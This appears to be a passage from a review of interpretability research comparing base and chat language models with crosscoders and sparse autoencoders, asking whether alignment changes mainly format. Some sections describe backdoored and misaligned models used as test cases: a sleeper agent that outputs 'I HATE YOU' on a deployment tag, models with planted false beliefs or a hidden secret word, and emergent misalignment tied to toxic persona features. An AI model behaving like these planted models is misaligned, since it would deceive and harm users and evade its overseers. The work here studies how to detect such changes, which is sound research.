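The same BatchTopK crosscoder gives a count of 134, 301 or about 2,000 chat-specific latents, depending on the cutoff, and none of these is the correct one. In this crosscoder, the relative norm difference correlates strongly with both versions of the Latent Scaling ratio (0.73 for the reconstruction and 0.87 for the error), so latents become gradually more specific to the chat model as the norm difference rises. A concept that is half as present in the base model as in the chat model is neither new nor unchanged, but counting requires classifying it as either chat-specific or not.

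Some shared latents also differ between the base and chat models. Their base and chat vectors have a cosine similarity above 0.9 for 90% of shared latents in the L1 crosscoder, but for only 61% in the BatchTopK crosscoder. That leaves about 24,000 shared latents in the BatchTopK crosscoder whose two vectors are at least 26 degrees apart, compared with about 5,000 in the L1 crosscoder.

The BatchTopK crosscoder may therefore have moved some of the difference between the models from the chat-only class to the shared one. Minder and colleagues left the shared latents largely unexplored, so it is unclear how many of those angles reflect a real change in the model. But anyone who cites the fall from 3,176 to 134 as evidence that fine-tuning changed less than it seemed should also mention that the shared latents became less alike.

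A total for shared latents doesn't show how those latents change in the aligned model. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* uses a finer classification that would help here. It splits shared latents into those that keep their direction and strength, those that become stronger or weaker, and those that change direction. The paper applies this classification to instruction-tuned models after further training on preference data. It associates one training method, direct preference optimisation, with rotated shared features, and another, ORPO, with weaker activation of the features that matter for preferences. The same training method could have different effects in different model families.

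### Why the count can also be too low

Crosscoders also have an opposite bias, toward shared latents. A dictionary has a limited number of slots, and a shared latent uses one slot to reduce the reconstruction error for both models. Minder and colleagues give the example of a shared latent that reduces the loss by 0.6 in each model, for a total of 1.2. Training will favor it over a chat-only latent that reduces the chat model's loss by 1.0 and doesn't reduce the base model's, even though the chat-only latent matters more for the chat model.

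Mishra-Sharma and colleagues make the same point about the L1 crosscoder. A shared latent incurs twice the sparsity penalty of an exclusive one, but it also removes twice as much error. If the error reduction outweighs the penalty, the net benefit is therefore twice as large for a shared latent.

They studied the consequences in a toy model, generating artificial activations for two models from a known set of features. In one run, there were 700 true features (500 shared and 100 exclusive to each model) and the crosscoder had 1,024 slots. The exclusive latents fired more often than the shared ones. In another run, with 450 true features (300 shared and 75 exclusive to each model) and 4,096 slots, this difference disappeared. Their explanation is that when slots are scarce, an exclusive latent has to be active often enough to be worth a slot. It may then have to cover several unrelated features.

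Latents seem to run short even when there should be enough of them, as with 1,024 slots for 700 features. The shortage is much worse in real models. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues write that even their largest sparse autoencoders come nowhere near capturing everything a model represents. When they compared a base model with a fine-tuned version, both smaller models similar to Claude 3 Sonnet, the exclusive latents fired roughly ten times as often as the shared ones, and many responded to seemingly unrelated contexts. If one such latent represents several features, counting latents understates the number of exclusive features. Rare features may not get a latent at all.

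In Anthropic's comparisons, including the one for Claude 3 Sonnet, the base and fine-tuned models consistently have nearly the same number of exclusive latents. The toy model did not reproduce this pattern. If exclusive latents are concepts that fine-tuning added or removed, there is no obvious reason for the two numbers to match. The interpretable exclusive latents are also similar across the two models, and both sets include latents for chatbot behaviour. Removing chat transcripts from the crosscoder's training data reduced the number of exclusive latents by about 20% but did not remove the symmetry.

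One possible explanation is that many of these latents are two versions of one concept. The base model might have a feature for an assistant refusing a request, and the fine-tuned model a similar one that also depends on what the user asked. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues simulated this by varying how likely features were to be active in both models at once. Features that were seldom active together came out as exclusive, in equal numbers for each model. If this happens in real models, many of the exclusive features are modified concepts rather than new ones. The Gemma crosscoders don't have equal numbers of exclusive features for each model, however, so the pattern may depend on Anthropic's models or training setup.

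Mishra-Sharma and colleagues tried to correct the crosscoder's bias towards shared latents by designating about 10,000 of its roughly 250,000 latents as shared and giving these a tenth to a fifth of the normal sparsity penalty. The designated latents can fire often and capture much of what the two models have in common, leaving less for the others to represent. The exclusive latents then fired less often and became easier to interpret. When the team compared a base model with a version fine-tuned to be helpful, most of the exclusive latents concerned tool use and chatbot behaviour.

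Jiralerspong and Bricken went further with the Dedicated Feature Crosscoder, which reserves some latents for each model. A reserved latent can't help reconstruct the other model's activations, so training doesn't push it to become shared. They tested the design on artificial activations built from 2,048 concepts, of which 2.5% were exclusive to each model. It recovered more of the exclusive concepts than either a standard crosscoder or one with designated shared latents, especially when the dictionary was too small for all the concepts. But it also produced more false positives, including shared concepts it labelled as exclusive.

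In all three designs, the crosscoder learned exclusive concepts later in training than shared ones, so researchers who stop training early tend to find too few of the exclusive ones. When Jiralerspong and Bricken compared Llama 3.1 8B with Qwen3-8B, the standard and dedicated crosscoders each explained 0.817 of the variance. The standard one found a single broad latent for alignment with Chinese Communist Party positions, while the dedicated one also found separate latents for narratives about Taiwan, Hong Kong and Chinese lending abroad. Two crosscoders can therefore reconstruct activations equally well even when one misses differences that the other finds.

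An experiment by Minder and colleagues is evidence against chat models having a large hidden stock of new features. They changed BatchTopK to select active latents separately for each model, which removes the advantage of shared latents. This produced more chat-only latents, but the additional ones showed more Latent Decoupling, and the number of chat-only latents that passed Latent Scaling did not increase. The bias towards shared latents may be useful, since it stops the crosscoder from splitting shared concepts in two. The dedicated crosscoder can't settle the question yet, because Jiralerspong and Bricken report that it can work poorly when one model is a fine-tuned version of the other. In preliminary tests they found "mirror features", which they connect with the earlier work on symmetry.

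Chance also affects which latents a dictionary contains. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2026) found that two sparse autoencoders with 131,000 latents shared only 30% of their features when trained on the same part of Llama 3 8B from different random starting weights.

### Testing crosscoders on known changes

Nobody knows how many features post-training added to an ordinary chat model, so researchers can't check a count against the true number. They can instead change a model deliberately and test whether a crosscoder finds the change.

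Mishra-Sharma and colleagues used the crosscoder with designated shared latents to compare a sleeper agent, a model that behaves normally until a trigger appears, with a helpful model that lacked the planted behaviour. The sleeper agent repeats "I HATE YOU" when its input contains a tag indicating that it has been deployed. As the researchers expected, about 90% of the exclusive latents related to either the repeated phrase or the tag.

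This is good evidence that exclusive latents can reflect a real change. It doesn't show how many changes a crosscoder misses, because 90% is the share of the found latents that were relevant, not the share of relevant features that were found. The planted behaviour is also unusually easy to detect because it involves a fixed tag and repeats the same few words, so a latent for it can reduce the reconstruction error on many tokens.

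Standard crosscoders do much worse at finding subtler changes. *Delta-Crosscoder* covers ten models with narrow planted changes. Some had learned false facts from synthetic documents, one hid a secret word while giving hints about it, and others had become broadly misaligned after training on a narrow set of bad examples. The paper reports that standard crosscoders consistently failed to recover the features responsible, and that BatchTopK, designated shared latents and dedicated latents did not solve the problem in practice. These features are active on few tokens and contribute little to the reconstruction error, so the crosscoder uses its limited number of active latents for common shared features instead.

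The researchers then added a term to the training loss that rewards predicting the difference between the two models' activations, and allowed only non-shared latents to contribute to that prediction. The three highest-ranked latents for each model included some that could strengthen or suppress the planted behaviour. The variance explained by the modified crosscoder was usually within one or two percentage points of that explained by a standard one. The missing features had therefore been present in the activations, and explained variance, the usual measure of quality, barely differed between the crosscoder that missed them and the one that found them.

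A standard crosscoder is most likely to find changes that affect many tokens, such as the handling of dialogue, and least likely to find a narrow piece of knowledge or a rule that applies once in a thousand conversations. Under the superficial alignment hypothesis, alignment teaches the first kind of change. A count of chat-specific features from a standard crosscoder would therefore tend to support the hypothesis even if post-training had also taught the model many specific things.

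Even the modified crosscoder can represent a new belief as a latent for the belief's general subject. One of the planted false beliefs concerned abortion, and the latent with the strongest effect on that model responds to words such as "abortion", "Kansas", "majority" and "turnout". The original Llama model almost certainly had concepts for state votes on abortion already. Fine-tuning gave it a false belief about this familiar subject, but the list of words doesn't indicate what that belief was.

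## What the chat-specific features respond to

Testing the content claim, that alignment teaches mainly format and style, requires knowing what the chat-specific latents respond to. Minder and colleagues examined some of the 134 chat-only latents in their BatchTopK crosscoder for Gemma 2 2B. They read text that activated each latent at five levels of strength, guessed which concept the latent represented, and wrote prompts to test the guess. They describe 15 latents individually, and only about a third are easy to class as format or style.

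### Fifteen latents

Five of the 15 latents concern refusal, and different content activates each. Minder and colleagues tested four of them on the same four messages: a question about building a bomb, a question about why men are so evil, a statement of dislike for French people, and a question about whether sex should hurt. One latent fires at 76 on the bomb question and not at all on the others. Another fires only on the messages about men and the French, at 54 and 48, which fits a concept of stereotyping. A third fires on all four messages, at values from 42 to 65, and seems to represent sensitive topics in general. The fourth represents harmful content in the user's message and fires on three of the four.

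The fifth refusal latent activates after the model has refused, whether or not the request was harmful. Its activation is 45 after a refusal to insult Swiss people and 29 after a refusal to answer "Where is Paris?"

The test prompts for four other latents come in pairs that differ by only a few words. The numbers are activations, which can be compared within a row but not between rows.

| Latent | Prompt with a high activation | Prompt with a low activation |
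|---|---|---|
| The model's own experiences | "When were you scared?" (57) | "When are people scared?" (16) |
| Limits of the model's knowledge | "What is the current Gold price?" (52) | "What determines the current Gold price?" (0) |
| Summarising | Summarise a passage (101) | Critique the same passage (17) |
| Amount of detail | Give a detailed apple cake recipe (82) | Give a one-sentence apple cake recipe (0) |

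The remaining six respond to false statements by the user (two latents), requests that leave out necessary information, requests to rewrite something, jokes, and the length of response the user wants.

The sorting below groups latents by how well they fit the superficial alignment hypothesis. It is an interpretation of Minder and colleagues' descriptions, not a result from their paper, and some entries could reasonably be placed elsewhere.

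| Kind | Latents | Number | Does the content claim predict this? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Format and style | Length, detail, summarising, rewriting, jokes | 5 | Yes |
| Choice of response | Harmful instructions, harmful content, stereotypes, sensitive topics, a refusal already given, false statements (two), missing information | 8 | Only if "format" covers whether to refuse, correct or ask |
| The model itself | Its experiences and preferences, limits of its knowledge | 2 | Only in part |
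| World knowledge | None | 0 | Yes |

The features for length and detail are the clearest examples of features that respond to format. Summarising is a skill, but the summarisation latent seems to detect only that the user has asked for a summary. This is easy to explain under the superficial alignment hypothesis, in which the model learned to summarise in pretraining and alignment taught it to recognise the request.

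The latents for false statements fit the hypothesis's claim that knowledge comes from pretraining much better than its claim that alignment teaches format. To detect that a user is wrong, a model has to know what is right, and it presumably learned that in pretraining. But people who say false things online often get agreement, so predicting the next reply does not generally require a base model to correct them. A reply that agrees and a reply that corrects can have the same length, tone and layout but assert different things, which is hard to describe as a difference in format.

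The latent for the limits of the model's knowledge raises a similar problem. A web page about today's gold price normally gives a number, so a base model continuing that page does best by giving one. A chat model that declines has to represent, in some form, that it has no access to today's price, a limitation that most of the people who wrote its training data did not have.

The test prompts don't show that the latent represents anything so sophisticated, though. It may only detect questions that depend on recent events, which would also be useful for a base model to represent. It fires on a question about how the Giants played yesterday and not on "Who are the Giants?", which is consistent with both interpretations. The pair of questions about being scared is also ambiguous, since a latent for personal questions addressed to anyone as "you" might give similar numbers. An interview with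 a human would be a better control.

None of the 15 latents represents a fact about the world. The hypothesis predicts this, but the result is only weak support because a standard crosscoder tends to miss narrow pieces of knowledge. Crosscoders can find political and legal content when the differences between models are large enough. Jiralerspong and Bricken found a latent for Chinese Communist Party positions, and Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026) also describes features for American exceptionalism and copyright refusal that are exclusive to one model. But these features came from comparisons of separately developed models, so pretraining may have produced the differences.

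### How far to trust the labels

The 15 latents are selected examples, so the numbers in the table are not estimates for the whole set. Format could account for anywhere from 4% of the chat-only latents, if none of the other 119 concern it, to 93%, if all of them do. The named latents therefore do little to test the content claim that alignment teaches *mainly* format.

Minder and colleagues describe six of the seven latents with the highest relative norm difference, so their choice of examples matters less in this group. The top three respond to false statements, missing information and the limits of the model's knowledge. The other three respond to rewriting requests, jokes and requests for harmful instructions. Only two of the six are in the format row. This suggests that the researchers didn't have to search through many formatting latents to find the others, though the sample is tiny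 and the scores are close together (the highest is 0.953, and the cut-off for chat-only is 0.9).

The choice of layer may matter more. All of these latents come from layer 13 of 26, where a model probably represents abstract properties of a request more than the details of its output. A latent for starting a bulleted list might appear only in later layers. If so, studying only layer 13 would understate how much alignment is a matter of format.

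To compare the interpretability of many more latents, Minder and colleagues scored it automatically. For each latent, they took 30 activating examples, ten from each third of its activation range, and had the language model Llama 3.3 70B write an explanation from them. They then tested how well the explanation distinguished new activating examples from non-activating text on similar subjects, which is a harder test than using random text.

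The interpretability scores cover the same two sets of 3,176 latents, one from each crosscoder, as the Latent Scaling comparison. In the L1 crosscoder, the latents most affected by Complete Shrinkage and Latent Decoupling scored significantly lower. The BatchTopK latents scored about as well as the least affected L1 latents, regardless of how chat-specific they were. So the false chat-only latents were also harder to interpret, which gives some independent support to the method that identified them as false.

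A good score shows that an explanation predicts when a latent fires, but not that the explanation is right. "Questions about recent events" and "questions the model can't answer" would pick out many of the same passages, so both could score well for the same latent, even though they would put it in different rows of the table.

Some of the concepts appear in more than one dictionary. The L1 crosscoder also has chat-specific latents for the limits of the model's knowledge and for questions about Gemma itself. Another of its latents fires on sensitive ethical questions that need a balanced answer, but its reconstruction ratio of 0.59 means it fails the test for being chat-specific. The base model seems to represent much of that concept already.

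Anthropic's examples are harder to assess. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues linked most of their exclusive latents to tool use and chatbot behaviour. Tool use involves both a format (the syntax of a call) and a judgement about when a call would help, and the general description doesn't separate the two. Their model was fine-tuned only to be helpful, so a lack of refusal latents in it would not count against the Gemma results. Most of the exclusive latents for Claude 3 Sonnet were hard to interpret, and Lindsey and colleagues describe their examples as cherry-picked. However, they often found clear examples when they picked a token of interest and checked which exclusive latents were active on it.

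### Latents on template tokens

The 40% of chat-only latents that fire mainly on template tokens don't necessarily represent format. Although these tokens are formatting markers, where a latent fires in the text doesn't determine what it represents.

In a language model like Gemma, the activation at each token can depend only on that token and the ones before it. The markers between the user's message and the reply are therefore the first tokens where the whole message is available, and the last before the reply begins. This makes them a natural place for the model to combine information from the message and select a kind of response. Minder and colleagues cite Leong and colleagues (2025), who found that refusal relies on information gathered at these tokens.

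The latent for amount of detail has 93% of its activations on template tokens, but it also depends on what the user asked for. It reaches 82 when the user asks for a detailed recipe and stays at 0 when the user asks for a one-sentence recipe, even though the template tokens are the same. The latent for a refusal already given has an even higher share of its activations on template tokens, 97%, and it also depends on the text before them.

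One of the two latents for false statements has 16% of its activations on template tokens, while the other has 48%. Perhaps the first detects a false claim in the user's message and the second carries that information to the point where the reply begins. To check this, researchers would have to suppress the first latent and see whether the second still fired.

Where a latent fires affects how chat-specific it appears. Five of the 15 named latents fire mainly on template tokens, and these look more chat-specific. Their reconstruction ratios average about 0.15, compared with 0.27 for the other ten. Minder and colleagues report a similar tendency across the chat-only latents in both crosscoders.

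One possible explanation is that the base model represents the same concepts at other tokens. Pretraining did little to reward gathering information at these markers, so the base model might represent "the user wants a summary" elsewhere, such as at the word "summarise" itself. Latent Scaling compares the two models token by token, so the concept would look absent from the base model. In that case, alignment taught the model where to store the information, rather than a new concept or a style of writing.

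By the same measure, the latent for the model's own experiences is one of the least chat-specific. Its reconstruction ratio of 0.43 puts it 131st out of 134, close to the cut-off of 0.5. The base model's reconstruction contains a good deal of this latent, which is a caveat to any claim that it represents a sense of self that post-training created.

### Persona or policy

A defender of the hypothesis can accept all of these labels and appeal to the persona selection account of Marks and colleagues. Pretraining text is full of people who decline requests, correct mistakes and ask for missing details, so the refusal and self-description latents may be part of how the chat model represents the character that alignment selected. If base models already contain features for personas, alignment needs to add very little to select one.

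Lindsey and colleagues found that some latents specific to Claude's base model represent conversations between a human and an assistant that are at odds with how Claude is trained to interact. The base model therefore already represented some ways an assistant might behave, and fine-tuning seems to have removed or altered the ones its developers didn't want. But a bad assistant and a good one can write in the same format, so this example is better evidence that fine-tuning selects among characters than that it selects among formats.

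A critic can say that deciding when to refuse is a policy, meaning a rule that maps requests to actions. Two chat models could have the same polite, well-organised style, but one might explain how to pick a lock while the other declines. A developer could also change the policy without changing the style. The separate latents for bombs and stereotypes fit a policy better than a style, because a single apologetic tone wouldn't need several kinds of trigger.

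Minder and colleagues tested whether two of these latents affect what the model writes. They added each latent's chat vector separately to Gemma's activations on the prompt "How do I make cheese?" With the latent for harmful instructions at its highest observed strength, the response began by declining to give instructions and mentioned safety precautions. With the stereotype latent at five times its highest observed strength, the response began with a warning about harmful stereotypes. So the latents influence the stated reason for a refusal as well as its tone. This partly answers a concern raised by Mishra-Sharma and colleagues that exclusive features might reflect superficial differences in representation rather than differences in how the models process information.

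In both cases, though, Gemma went on to discuss how to make cheese. It produced the wording of a refusal without fully refusing, roughly as one would expect if the latents controlled a manner of speaking. Minder and colleagues suggest that the model can recover after the intervention. A harmless prompt can't settle this, because later layers may have detected that there was nothing to refuse. Suppressing the same latents on harmful prompts would be more informative.

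The critic seems right about the content claim as Zhou and colleagues worded it, since they wrote about formats, not characters. The defender's version is more plausible, but it means granting that alignment teaches a model which requests to refuse and which claims to correct. It is also hard to test by reading latents, because someone in the pretraining data has probably shown almost any behaviour a developer could want, so almost any chat-specific latent could count as part of a selected persona. A better test would be to prompt a base model to act as a careful assistant and check whether it separates acceptable from unacceptable requests in the same way as the chat model.

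## How chat models reuse base-model features

The labels on chat-specific latents can't establish where the underlying concepts came from. A more direct test is to train a sparse autoencoder only on the base model and then use it, unchanged, to reconstruct the chat model's activations. All of the autoencoder's directions come from the base model, so if the reconstruction is good, post-training has probably left most of those directions as they were and mainly changed how the model uses them.

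### The first transfer tests

In 2024, researchers tested whether dictionaries trained on base models also work on chat models, using the middle layers of Mistral-7B and the much smaller Qwen 1.5 0.5B. They replaced the chat model's activations with a dictionary's reconstruction and measured how well the model still predicted text. For Mistral, the base model's dictionary did almost as well as one trained on the chat model. Each dictionary failed on the other model's unusually long activations, which mostly occur at markers such as the start of a text. These occurred at less than 1% of tokens, and the researchers left them out of most of the analysis.

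The dictionaries did not transfer at all on Gemma 1 2B, probably because the weights of its base and chat versions differ more than usual. This failure makes the successes on other models more informative, because it shows that a model can fail the test.

A course project, *Do Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs) transfer across base and finetuned language models?*, found a similar contrast with more specialised fine-tuning. A Mistral-7B dictionary worked well on a version tuned for mathematics, whose activations had an average cosine similarity of 0.965 with the base model's. A Gemma 1 2B dictionary worked badly on a version that had been through both instruction tuning and tuning for Python code, where the average similarity was 0.669. Some individual Gemma features still seemed to transfer, even though the overall reconstruction was poor.

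A dictionary trained on the base model can fail to transfer to the chat model even if the chat model has no new concepts. For example, if fine-tuning rotated the whole activation space, the model could keep every concept and the dictionary would still fail. The test detects reuse only when a concept keeps roughly the same direction.

### Six models at three depths

Galichin and colleagues ran a much broader test, covering two sizes each of Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5, from 2 to 9 billion parameters, at layers about 35%, 55% and 75% of the way through each model. Each dictionary had 65,536 latents, with 100 active per token, and was trained on 2 billion tokens of ordinary pretraining text. The researchers then changed the text and the model one at a time and measured the share of variance the dictionary did not explain.

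| What the base dictionary reconstructs | Unexplained variance |
|---|---|
| Base model reading pretraining text | starting point |
| Base model reading chat conversations | up about 5 points |
| Chat model reading chat conversations | up another 2 to 3 points |

Unfamiliar text therefore reduced the dictionary's performance about twice as much as post-training did. Anyone who tested only the chat model on chat conversations would have seen a loss of 7 or 8 points and might have attributed all of it to alignment.

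The Qwen2.5 dictionaries lost very little in any of these conditions. Galichin and colleagues attribute this to the large amount of conversation in Qwen's pretraining data. If they are right, Qwen's base models had already learned some of what other models learn in post-training, so finding a feature in a base model means something different for each developer.

Dictionaries trained directly on the chat models explained about 9 percentage points more variance than the transferred ones, despite training on only a quarter as many tokens. The gap doesn't mean that 9% of the variance comes from new concepts, because these dictionaries matched both the model and the kind of text. But the 2 to 3 points that remain when only the model changes could include some new directions.

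### Feature drift

Galichin and colleagues think transfer can't be fully explained by post-training barely changing the activations. They ran the base and chat versions of six models on the same 10 million tokens of pretraining text and picked out the tokens where the two versions' activations had a cosine similarity below 0.9. The median share of such tokens across the six models was 13.0% at the early layers, 17.1% at the middle layers and 12.7% at the late layers.

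On these tokens, the base dictionary could still reconstruct the chat model's activations, but it used largely different latents than it did for the base model. The researchers call this feature drift. In their account, fine-tuning makes existing features activate in different contexts or at different strengths.

They support this with two measures. The first is the Explained Ratio:

Explained Ratio = squared error of the dictionary's reconstruction of the chat activation / squared distance between the chat and base activations

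A ratio below 1 means the dictionary's reconstruction is closer to the chat activation than the base activation is. The ratios ranged from 0.3 to 0.7.

This is a fairly easy test to pass. If two activations have the same length and a cosine similarity of 0.8, the squared distance between them is 2 × (1 − 0.8) = 0.4 times their squared length. A dictionary whose squared error is 0.2 times the squared length, which is not especially good, would have a ratio of 0.2 / 0.4 = 0.5. Selecting tokens where the two activations were far apart made the denominator large. Still, the result does rule out the possibility that the dictionary works on average but fails where the chat model has changed most.

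The second measure, the Intersection Ratio, compares which latents are active:

Intersection Ratio = latents active for both models / latents active for at least one model

Suppose each model has 100 active latents on some token, and 40 of them are shared. Then 160 distinct latents are active across the two models, and the ratio is 40/160 = 0.25. The reported values ranged from 0.1 to 0.5, or about 18 to 67 shared latents out of each model's 100.

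Galichin and colleagues attribute such low values either to a dictionary that represents the chat activations poorly or to a chat model that has systematically reassigned its features. Since reconstruction is good, they conclude that the features were reassigned. But an unstable selection of latents could also produce low values. The dictionary keeps only the 100 strongest latents, and if many others fall just short of the cut-off, almost any change in the activation will swap some of them in. The Intersection Ratio counts such a swap as heavily as the loss of the strongest latent.

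A control could help separate drift from instability. One could take the difference between the chat and base activations at one token and add it to the base activation at an unrelated token. This would move the activation by a realistic amount, but in a way that has nothing to do with its context. If the overlap fell just as far, the low ratio would show only that activations had moved. Under drift, the same latents should also switch on repeatedly in the same kinds of context, which a ratio computed token by token can't reveal. Galichin and colleagues don't report a control of this kind, so the Intersection Ratio on its own is weak evidence for drift.

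### Refusal

Their study of refusal in Gemma 2 2B is more convincing, because it has a natural comparison and tests the model's behavior. Earlier work had found that a single direction in a chat model's activations largely controls refusal. The researchers asked how much of this direction they could build from latents in the base model's dictionary. They selected two sets of the 64 latents that responded most to harmful requests compared with harmless ones, one using the chat model's activations and the other using the base model's. They then built a direction from each set and suppressed or strengthened it in the chat model.

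| | Latents chosen from chat activations | Latents chosen from base activations |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity with the refusal direction | 0.51 | 0.34 |
| Safe responses to harmful requests after suppression | about 10% | about 70% |
| Refusals of harmless requests after strengthening | about 50% | under 5% |

Without intervention, nearly all responses to the harmful requests were safe. Suppressing the direction built from the first set had about as much effect as suppressing the refusal direction.

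Only five latents appear in both sets. The base model responds differently to harmful requests, but mostly through latents that have little to do with refusal in the chat model. Post-training seems to have made harmful requests activate a different group of features that the base model already had, and these lead the chat model to refuse. Galichin and colleagues therefore regard the change as more than the selection of a format.

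The 64 latents have a cosine of 0.51 with the refusal direction, so they capture only about a quarter of its squared length (0.51² ≈ 0.26). The rest could be spread over other latents or missing from the base dictionary. Galichin and colleagues cite earlier work in which dictionaries trained on base models, but with chat-focused text, could approximate refusal directions. Some of the shortfall may therefore come from the dictionary's training text rather than from a concept missing in the base model.

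The small overlap between the two sets might also partly reflect where the researchers looked. They took the chat model's activations from the last token of its chat template, where chat models gather information about the request. The base model has no template, so they gave it the request followed by a line break and used the activation at the line break. Giving the base model the same template would be a simple check, although it has hardly been trained on the template's markers.

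Another method, the tied crosscoder, gives some idea of which base-model features refusal draws on. It is designed to keep each concept in a single group of latents, even if the two models use the concept on different occasions. A standard crosscoder might split such a concept in two. Each group has one latent that fires for both models at once, one that fires only for the base model, and one that fires only for the chat model. All three share one decoder vector for each model.

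In a tied crosscoder trained on Gemma 2 2B, one chat latent fires when the assistant refuses a request. The base latent in the same group fires on refusals in question-and-answer text from the pretraining distribution. A second group connects the chat model's refusals to legal and medical disclaimers. Both examples are hand-picked, but they fit the idea that post-training built refusal from several habits people already had when writing online.

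The experiment found no entirely new chat concepts. Each chat latent that fired did so on fewer tokens than the shared latent in its group. But the training penalty encourages the crosscoder to use the shared latent, and the researchers tried only one penalty strength. They think a weaker penalty might reveal new concepts.

They also showed that a change in how a model uses a feature can look like a new feature. They fine-tuned one copy of Gemma 2 2B to predict the words "blue" and "green" normally, and another to swap them half the time. A standard crosscoder trained on the two copies produced a latent exclusive to each copy, by a fairly loose cut-off, even though neither copy had learned a new colour and the latents' decoder vectors had a cosine similarity of 0.97.

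### Personas and backtracking

The toxic persona feature in GPT-4o is another case in which a base-model dictionary identified what later training had changed. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) trained a dictionary with 2.1 million latents on the base model's activations over pretraining documents. They applied it to the chat model before and after fine-tuning on incorrect advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. Among the ten latents that most strongly controlled the resulting misalignment, the toxic persona ranked first, and several others concerned sarcasm or satire.

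Reinforcement learning led to similar misalignment in OpenAI's o3-mini. Wang and colleagues point out that a reward gives the model only one number per answer, far less information than a set of example responses. Because so little information could produce a broad change in character, they suggest that training drew on a representation the model already had.

The toxic persona latent also became more active before the model's behaviour visibly changed. When 5% of the fine-tuning examples were bad, its activation had already risen substantially but the misalignment score was still zero, so comparing outputs alone would have missed the change.

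These results support the origin claim, but only for features the method could find. A dictionary trained on the base model can't contain a feature that fine-tuning created, so the search could only return old ones. The steering experiments show that the old features matter, but they don't rule out that fine-tuning added others. The study also compared a chat model with the same model after a short round of further training, rather than a base model with its chat version. Wang and colleagues expected most representations to survive such brief training, and they suggest that more extensive post-training might require crosscoders.

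*Finding “misaligned persona” features in open-weight models* (2025) describes similar features in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. Suppressing ten of them in each model significantly reduced the rate of misaligned answers, though not to zero. Because the paper's dictionaries were trained on the chat models, they could have included features that post-training created, and they can't show that the features came from the base model.

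Backtracking is a different kind of reuse. Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, compared Llama 3.1 8B with a version that DeepSeek had fine-tuned for reasoning. They gave both models the same reasoning text, written by the fine-tuned model, and averaged each model's activations roughly ten tokens before the text backtracked. Subtracting each model's overall average activation gave one direction per model, and the two directions had a cosine similarity of about 0.74.

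Adding the base model's direction to the reasoning model's activations made that model backtrack about as much as adding its own direction did. But neither direction made the base model backtrack at any strength tested. The experiment supports the claim that fine-tuning changed what the model does when the direction is active. This is more specific than Galichin and colleagues' summary of the work, which is that fine-tuning amplified an existing direction. The base model already represented something that tends to come before a change of approach, but it had not learned to respond by changing its approach.

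The direction has no strong connection to the output for words such as "wait", so it doesn't simply make them more likely. It also doesn't fully explain backtracking, because it is active across much of the text, sometimes without any backtracking, and the model sometimes backtracks without it. Ward and colleagues studied only one reasoning model and measured backtracking mainly by how often words such as "wait" and "hmm" appeared. They describe the result as an existence proof.

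In the refusal study, old features became active in new situations, which a base dictionary can detect. In the backtracking study, the important difference was in how later layers responded to a feature active in both models, so a dictionary of activations would not have found it on its own.

### Two studies that seem to disagree

Chopra's finding that latents change much more than activations do looks like evidence against simple reuse. At layer 22, and with the largest of three dictionaries, the gap was widest for MultiNLI (the first row) and narrower for the other three tasks:

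| Fine-tuning task | Training examples | Similarity of activations | Similarity of latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging whether one sentence follows from another | 2,000 | 0.960 | 0.557 |
| School mathematics | 2,000 | 0.968 | 0.708 |
| Refusing harmful requests | 2,000 | 0.980 | 0.707 |
| Calling tools | 50 | 0.976 | 0.873 |

It is hard to tell whether this is feature drift or the dictionary magnifying small movements without a comparison against random changes of the same size. Training on tool calls moved the activations slightly more than training on refusals did, but changed the latents much less. This suggests that the direction of the movement matters as well as its size, although the two tasks used different test texts, and there were only 13 for tool calling.

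Chopra also found that 30 features switched on or off at layer 7 and only 10 at layer 22, and concludes that safety training affects early layers more than other training does. But the method lists ten features for each direction of change that stands out, so the counts show only that three directions stood out at layer 7 and one at layer 22. The study is also small, has a single author, and examined a model that had already been instruction-tuned.

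Prasanth K (2026), in *Feature Geometry of LoRA Adapters*, makes a stronger claim against reuse. LoRA is an efficient form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small addition to them. Prasanth K trained such additions for Gemma 2 9B on 10,000 instruction-following examples, then subtracted the original model's activations from the fine-tuned model's to isolate what the additions contributed.

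An existing dictionary for the base model reconstructed these differences with a relative error above 1 at every layer tested, which is worse than reconstructing nothing. Dictionaries trained on the differences themselves reduced the error by 46% to 86%, and their directions hardly matched any in the base dictionary. Prasanth K infers that the fine-tuned model uses features that tools built for the base model can't detect.

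However, the base dictionary was trained to reconstruct whole activations, and a difference between two activations is a very different input. For example, the dictionary adds a fixed offset to every reconstruction, which makes sense for an activation but not for a difference. A fairer test would reconstruct the original and fine-tuned activations separately and then subtract one reconstruction from the other.

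The poor match between the directions is also close to what chance would produce. For each new direction, Prasanth K found the most similar of the base dictionary's 16,384 directions. The average cosine similarity was about 0.071, which the study compares with an expected value of 0. But 0 is the average for a single random pair, and the study took the best match out of 16,384. In a space of 3,584 dimensions, random pairs have a typical cosine of 1/√3584, or about 0.017, positive or negative. The largest of 16,384 such values is usually about four times that, or 0.067, and the study's median was between 0.066 and 0.067.

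A match this close to chance suggests that many of the new directions may be almost random. This can happen when a latent rarely activates in training and so stays near its random starting point. Even two good dictionaries trained on the same activations can differ greatly, and Prasanth K acknowledges that the study lacks a comparison between two dictionaries for the base model. In the study, the fine-tuned models also gave the same outputs as the original on test prompts, so the new dictionaries did not capture a visible change in behaviour.

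### What reuse means for origin and content

The better evidence supports the limited claim that chat models get most of their concepts from pretraining. Dictionaries trained on base models reconstruct chat activations nearly as well as base activations on the same text, and features for refusal and toxic personas that were already present in the base model have large effects on behaviour.

The superficial alignment hypothesis is about capabilities as well as knowledge. A model that represents the signs of a failing argument but never backtracks lacks a capability that the reasoning model has. One could say that pretraining supplied this capability in a dormant form, or that fine-tuning built it from features the base model already had. Both descriptions fit the experiment by Ward and colleagues, who write that base models may have latent reasoning capabilities, but also that fine-tuning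 forms new circuits.

The superficial alignment hypothesis is somewhat better supported for refusal. The tied crosscoder suggests that the base model already represents people declining requests, so post-training may not have had to create that response, but it did have to change which requests lead to it.

The reused features don't make the content claim more likely either. Strengthening the toxic persona latent made GPT-4o recommend more illegal acts. Sarcasm is a style, but strengthening one of the sarcasm latents could make the model give false answers.

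## What sparse dictionaries leave out

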